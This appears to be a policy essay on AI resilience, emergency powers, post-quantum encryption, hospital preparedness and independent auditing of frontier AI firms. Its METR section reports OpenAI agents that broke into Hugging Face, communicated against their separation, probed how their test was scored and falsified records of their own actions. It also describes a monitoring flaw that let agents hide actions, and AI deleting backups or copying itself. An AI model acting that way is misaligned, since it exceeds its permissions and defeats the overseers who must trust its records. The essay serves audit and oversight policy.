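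The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it brittle, because one leak or one cheaper way to train models could defeat it. Like Naam, they worry that one flaw could expose everyone who uses the same model, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. They prefer defences close to the harm, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, which hinders a bioterrorist whether the instructions came from an AI system or a library.

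In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add evidence from software security. Automated tools surpassed people at finding certain software flaws years before language models did, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted the tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

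Some argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to act together, and the US government is bad at coordinating them. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can do it with one order and the companies bear the cost.

Much of what they recommend, including early warning, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. They concede that other measures, such as releasing open models and having competing regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That approach is reasonable for regulators, because a legislature can merge them again, but not for open models, because their release is permanent.

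### Harms that leave no time to recover

Resilience depends on having something left to recover and enough time to recover it. If an epidemic doubles every three days, cases will grow about 1,000-fold during a response that takes 30 days to organise, but only eightfold during one that takes nine. Faster preparation helps only if somebody detects the outbreak early.

Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Remedies do nothing against extinction, for instance. If they also did nothing in the power grid example, expected damage would fall to 28% rather than 14%.

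An AI system might also obstruct the recovery by deleting backups or copying itself to new machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, it calls for investment now in limiting what an AI could attack, because a response afterwards would come too late. Bernardi and colleagues propose that government agencies remove AI systems that make harmful decisions in important posts, but this assumes that people would still be able to remove them.

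Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is incoherent. Anyone who agrees can rely on resilience against nearly every danger from AI, but those who disagree will also want to prevent any loss of control. Mengesha wants far more resilience but still thinks spending on prevention has higher expected value where human survival is at stake.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

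Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their later essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers warrant "extraordinary" government action. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear such powers will grow, since every cheaper or more capable model would seem to justify tighter control.

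Their best example is encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But governments don't always give powers back. Dynamite bombings helped bring about the expansion of FBI surveillance.

This is a strong argument against powers that officials improvise during a crisis, but a weaker one against powers that a legislature debates and limits beforehand. A government that has prepared nothing is more likely to improvise.

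An expiry date on emergency powers helps only if the people who hold the powers can't extend them alone. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Ministers didn't use the Act even for Covid-19, so it is more useful as a model for new AI powers than as a replacement for them. For example, a law could let a named official suspend a model for 14 days and order a firm to keep its logs, but require a vote and a published explanation for any extension.

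### What early work on encryption bought

The security of internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Since 1994 researchers have known that a large quantum computer could solve the ones in common use. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first "post-quantum" standards in 2024, though nobody had built a quantum computer that could break the old methods.

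In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

Because replacement encryption standards existed, governments could tell organisations to speed up a switch already under way. NIST had taken eight years to choose and publish those standards. Without them, governments would have had to start a similar search while others might be looking for the same weaknesses. The standards were meant to protect against quantum computers, but they also turned out to help against AI, because the response to either threat is to replace the old mathematics. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that even if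 the discovery was unexpected, it was broadly "in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, began preparing in 2019 and turned on post-quantum encryption for the websites it serves in 2022 (Cloudflare, 2026). *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that most of the company's human traffic had this protection by October 2025. The share was 73% by December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

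That figure could give a false sense of safety, because it covers only the connection between a person's browser and Cloudflare. The data usually travels on to the server that runs the website, and only 18% of those servers support the new encryption. If every server handled the same amount of traffic and the two shares were independent, only about 13% of connections would be protected all the way from browser to server. Tom's Hardware reports that health care, aviation and industrial control are slow to change.

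Besides encryption, institutions also need to protect the related methods that computers use to prove who they are. Someone who could forge that proof might send out malicious software disguised as an update. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) explains that keys used for many years are the most exposed, because an attacker who obtains one keeps access until somebody notices. The American deadlines in the table below come from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

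| Who has to switch | Target before December | After the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, for proof of identity | 2029 | 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for their own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027 |
| New US national security systems | From 2027 | Speed up immediately |
| Old US national security systems | Phase out by 2030 if they can't switch | Speed up immediately |
| Britain's highest-priority services | 2031 | 2031, under review |
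| All other British systems | 2035 | 2035, under review |

Organisations that put off switching to post-quantum encryption may now pay more for it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that buyers may have to replace equipment that checks its basic software with methods that can't be updated after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Attackers also record encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, and no amount of later spending can protect the copies they already have. If a hospital finishes switching in 2035 and its patients' records must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to hold until 2055.

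The new standards may not last forever either. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on two of them. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes an IBM cryptographer as saying that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. The attack is no practical danger, but it supports the experts' advice to build systems in which engineers can easily swap one method for another, in case a weakness is found in a standard everyone now trusts.

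Nobody outside the companies and a few governments can say how much harm the early work prevented. The American and British authorities say the findings pose no immediate, widespread threat. If nothing bad happens, some people will conclude that the hurry was unnecessary.

### The Year 2000 and the preparedness paradox

Whitehouse compared the complexity of the switch to the Year 2000 repairs, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. That comparison may make it harder to ask for funding. Estimates of worldwide spending on those repairs ran to $300 billion or more, very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed.

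A decade without a disaster is weak evidence about whether a programme to prevent one worked or was needed. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a programme cuts that chance to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 95% with the programme and 60% without it. If the danger was imaginary, the chance is 100% either way.

Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States and Britain to prepare for the Y2K computer bug, but they also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued from such cases that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that organisations could often have waited and fixed systems when they failed.

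He is probably right about many minor systems. But countries that spent little also tended to depend less on computers and benefited from other countries' work. When an American software company repaired a product, its Italian customers could install the same repair. Countries that started late could also concentrate on the systems that had caused trouble elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence that light preparation didn't lead to collapse when other countries prepared heavily. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired the banks' central computers, because no large country tried that.

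The faults themselves are better evidence of whether the Year 2000 repairs were needed. In early 2000, a date error caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff didn't discover it for months. People preparing for an AI emergency should record the faults they find and repair, and the drills they fail, so that they can later show what the money bought. They will need this record more than the Year 2000 programmers did, since an AI emergency has no set date on which everyone can see whether the work succeeded.

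### One hospital group's plan

This example uses an imaginary group with five hospitals and a yearly budget of $2 billion. The costs in its plan are also invented, but they show roughly how the work might be divided.

| Step | Owner | Cost in the first year | Finish by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an incident commander for every shift, with written authority to disconnect any system | Chief executive | $0.1 million | Month 1 |
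| List the systems that rely on AI, outside networks or old encryption, and how long patients can manage without each | Chief information officer and senior doctors | $0.4 million | Month 3 |
| Require suppliers to report AI incidents within 24 hours, and to provide an off switch for AI features and replaceable encryption | Head of purchasing | $0.2 million | Month 4, for new contracts |
| Copy drug charts, allergies and appointments four times a day to ward computers that work without the network | Chief pharmacist | $1.5 million | Month 6 |
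| Train staff to work on paper for three days | Chief nurse | $1.8 million | Month 8 |
| Keep backups that nobody can delete over the network, and clean machines to restore them on | Chief information officer | $3 million | Month 9 |
| Run two full drills a year | Head of emergency planning | $1 million | First drill in month 10 |

The total is $8 million, or 0.4% of the budget. A doctor could fairly object that this money could instead pay for nurses to treat patients who are ill now. But the paper charts, backups and drills would be just as useful in an ordinary ransomware attack or a network failure. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating existing dangers as AI dangers and then paying for fixes that work only against AI. In this plan, only the list of systems and the supplier contracts, which together cost $0.6 million, are specific to AI, and even they cover other things. If the group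 can't afford everything, it should start with the commander and the ward copies, which protect patients in the first hours.

For the first drill, the head of emergency planning hands a pharmacist a card saying that the AI system that suggests drug doses has doubled several of them. The supplier, played by a colleague, doesn't know whether other hospitals have the same problem. The commander has 30 minutes to decide whether to disconnect the system, and one ward has an hour to move to paper. That ward has extra staff, and its real computers stay on in case a patient needs them. On later cards, staff learn that the telephone directory was on the network and that someone has locked the administrators' accounts. On another day, engineers try to restore the records on clean machines within 24 hours, using only the protected backups.

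In some drills, the strange doses should turn out to be a typing error. The commander then practises reconnecting the system and explaining the interruption. Nobody should punish a commander for a reasonable false alarm. Disconnecting a healthy system can also hurt patients, so the commander's authority could expire after four hours unless the chief executive confirms the decision.

The first drill will probably go badly. If the second goes perfectly, the planner should make the next one harder, because staff may have only learned the script. The board should see the times and failures from every drill and how long the generators could run on the fuel in the tanks. It should then ask the grid operator how long it would take to restart the grid after an attack. If a restart would take six days and the fuel would last four, the group needs more fuel or a written agreement on which patients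 to move first.

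## Getting independent scrutiny of the firms that know most

A hospital can test its own generators but not the AI models its suppliers build on. The frontier firms hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are, and they keep their strongest models for internal use. They also have a stake in how others interpret the evidence. Playing down the danger can help a firm sell more and release sooner, while playing it up can attract investors or win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Independent scrutiny can correct for both because the firm doesn't control the people who examine its systems and safety claims, and can't dismiss them for what they find.

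Outside reviewers can judge a firm's evidence quite differently from the firm itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but few readers could have seen on their own how weakly it was supported.

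### What a trusted test is worth

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a firm may release a new model, and that releasing a safe model is worth 100 points, releasing a dangerous one is worth −400, and blocking the release is worth 0. If the chance of danger is 25%, releasing is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25, so the regulator should block it. If the chance is 5%, releasing is worth 75, so the regulator should allow it. The two choices are equally good at 20%, so officials have to settle whether the chance is 5% or 25% before they can agree on what to do.

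The regulator could also use a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If it releases only models that pass, the expected value at a 25% chance of danger is 0.75 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 400 = 57.5. At a 5% chance it is 83.5, which also beats allowing every release. Following the test is the best policy whenever the chance of danger is between 2.7% and 69%, so the officials no longer need to settle the number. If they had all been sure that the chance was 1%, the test would have been useless because they would have allowed the release whatever the result, so scrutiny is most valuable to people who don't know the probability.

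A firm that can choose which version of its model the examiners test, or which tasks they set, can make them less likely to catch a dangerous model.

| | Trusted test | Test the firm can bias |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models it catches | 90% | 45% |
| Share of safe models it wrongly fails | 10% | 10% |
| Value if the chance of danger is 25% | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| Chances of danger at which following it is best | 2.7% to 69% | 5.3% to 29% |

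Exaggerating the danger also makes a test less useful. If the trusted test wrongly failed half of all safe models, its value at a 25% chance of danger would fall to 27.5. The result is worst when the regulator doesn't know about the bias. If the firm weakens the test so that it catches only 20% of dangerous models, a regulator who still releases every model that passes gets a value of −12.5, which is worse than blocking every model without a test.

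Whoever sets up scrutiny has to decide who appoints and pays the examiners, what they may see, what they must publish, and who acts on their findings. They also have to protect the examiners and the employees who talk to them.

### Who appoints and pays

In most industries, a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses the auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a system with strict formal rules. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visited them three times a year, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor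 that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Yet auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invented ten readings would have had an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

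Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. When the engineers measured the same plants, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking better auditors.

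Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, where the regulator was most likely to cut off the electricity. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

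The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, but the trial's numbers don't. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist its operators. A second evaluator could expose invented or careless results by rerunning a sample of the first one's tests on the same model, but this wouldn't expose a test that measured the wrong thing. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year of the trial, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model.

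Auditors' fees may matter less for AI than they did in Gujarat. METR doesn't take payment from the firms it assesses, but it can't examine their internal models unless they invite it. The most useful part of the Gujarat reform for AI is therefore that plants could not choose or dismiss their auditors.

### What the examiners can see

An examiner whom the firm can't dismiss may still depend on the firm for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration had long let aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification of new planes, partly because they knew the planes best. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials who decided how much training airline crews would need, by hiding how much the software could do.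 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for examining frontier firms, treats the crashes as a warning about self-certification and deference to a company under commercial pressure.

The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment starting soon.

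| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents about it | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, safety documents, samples of training logs, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | During 2026 |
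| 3, high | Years | Every model, decision and relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced firms. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level 1. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic cited was already in the public version of its report. At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the firm isn't trying to deceive them, so they might well miss a deception like the one at Boeing. Only level 4 would be strong enough to verify an agreement between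 rivals such as the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A firm may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with wider permissions. It may also change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit ends. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change.

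### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research investigate on its premises. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the findings and the terms of the investigation, so the case is a good test of how much scrutiny by invitation can achieve.

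OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them among the records. They concluded that the agents in their records wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other examiners could use this check because it tests for missing evidence without relying on the firm's word.

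They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. Some had also worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small experiments in doing so. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an audit of its public products alone would have missed the model most involved.

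OpenAI had set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators could get data only by asking for it, and they couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. A regulator would have needed to know all three to decide whether the company could safely resume.

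According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies dealt with the causes, which could take weeks or months. It would also examine whether agents would go further in other circumstances. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's investigation can't confirm or refute that, because it also didn't cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern.

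The investigators didn't have time to read the records themselves, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading, using free access from OpenAI worth about $400,000. The copies made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of the copies lying, but says it might have missed one.

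OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. METR says it disclosed in the report any other cuts that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging firms from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated the cuts. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness is a reason to trust it. But an auditor in the Gujarat trial had much less reason to worry about being invited back, because the plant could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor.

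Examiners who can't force a firm to hand over evidence can at least tell readers what is missing. METR had the right to publish the limits of its evidence, which probably helped it get more from OpenAI. OpenAI supplied about 285 records for the first two visits. After METR noted gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much fuller set.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Examiners also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but they gave no details and put nothing in writing.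 He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

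OpenAI says it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

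Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the breach was. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an investigator something important. Either way, OpenAI investigated the alleged breach, judged it and decided the punishment. Its remaining employees now have a reason to say less to assessors.

A firm and its examiners could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing what staff may share and letting someone outside the firm settle disputes. The law gives staff only partial protection. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it, but it does not list private assessors. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for outside researchers and auditors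 who act in good faith and follow established practice.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give resident evaluators the same access as employees. Employees can read code, search internal messages and ask colleagues difficult questions, while outsiders may see only the finished product.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system it uses to monitor its agents. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards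 in use, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators weren't free to reveal what OpenAI had cut from the summary.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
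| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mother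 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams too.

Apollo's publication terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If Apollo can't independently establish something an employee tells it, it may publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

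Zvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders this much access, and the four organisations may well find things its staff have missed. But OpenAI still has considerable control over what they find, because it approves the assessors and chooses whom they interview.

### The rules in force

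OpenAI said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of getting problems fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

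CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted for these steps. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then to review compliance.

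Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own examiner, and nobody repeats the examiner's work. Plants had the same arrangement under Gujarat's old system, but the accord is weaker in one respect, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

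The laws are stricter about disclosure than about outside examination. SB 53 has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publication rules and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the European Union, firms can choose to follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

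| Rule | Outside examination | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator that the firm hires | A committee of the firm's own board |
| California's SB 53 | Not compulsory, but firms must disclose how far they use outside evaluators | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not compulsory | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
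| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The European Commission, which can fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under the AI Act |

Brundage and colleagues judge that the European code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the two state laws cover each only in part. Among these rules, only the AI Act lets a public body choose who examines a model, by allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts. The code lets a firm go without an outside evaluator if it can't find a qualified one, which shows the practical difficulty of getting outside scrutiny.

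### Objections to outside scrutiny

Critics of scrutiny by invitation worry that the firms will capture their examiners. METR's account of its own drafting shows that this danger exists even when no money changes hands. Firms also help to write the rules for examining them. In May OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to test frontier models. OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform emerging standards. It would be foolish to ignore its engineers, who know a lot about testing such models, but somebody else should decide which recommendations become standards.

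Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because this spreads power over AI among more institutions. The nonprofit could also collect fees from the AI firms, assign auditors to them and have a second team repeat some of the tests, which would reproduce most of the Gujarat reform.

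The firms' main objection is that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable when an idea worth a few months' lead can fit in one sentence. Other industries have ways to limit the risk, such as letting only a few members of a team see the most sensitive material. In the summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied the evaluators on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building. These precautions allow deep access without giving the firm control of the conclusions. If the two sides disagree about whether a passage is a trade secret or just embarrassing, an independent referee could read it and decide.

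A shortage of auditors is harder to fix than a shortage of money. If all six signatories of the accord each paid $5 million a year for audits, the $30 million total would be about 0.02% of what Anthropic and OpenAI together earn in a year. But METR could spare only two people for the Hugging Face investigation, and choosing assessors at random would offer little protection against capture if there were only a handful to choose from. Auditors can share specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, and regulators can start with the few most advanced firms. AI can do some of the reading, though METR's experience shows that people need time to check the AI's work, preferably with the help of a model from a different developer.

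Approval can also mislead the people who rely on it. Accountants have long dealt with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud, though auditors have promised much less. After a three-week test, examiners might be justified in saying only that they found no evidence that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An advertisement might then describe the system as "independently tested for safety". As in the example of the biased test, a regulator or customer who trusts the label too much can end up worse off than one who has no label.

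Auditors can make this less likely by stating the assurance level, the exact systems they examined, the evidence the firm refused to provide and the date the finding expires. A hospital's head of purchasing can ask every AI supplier for those four things. If the supplier has changed the model since the audit, or can't say whether it has, the hospital should treat the model as untested.
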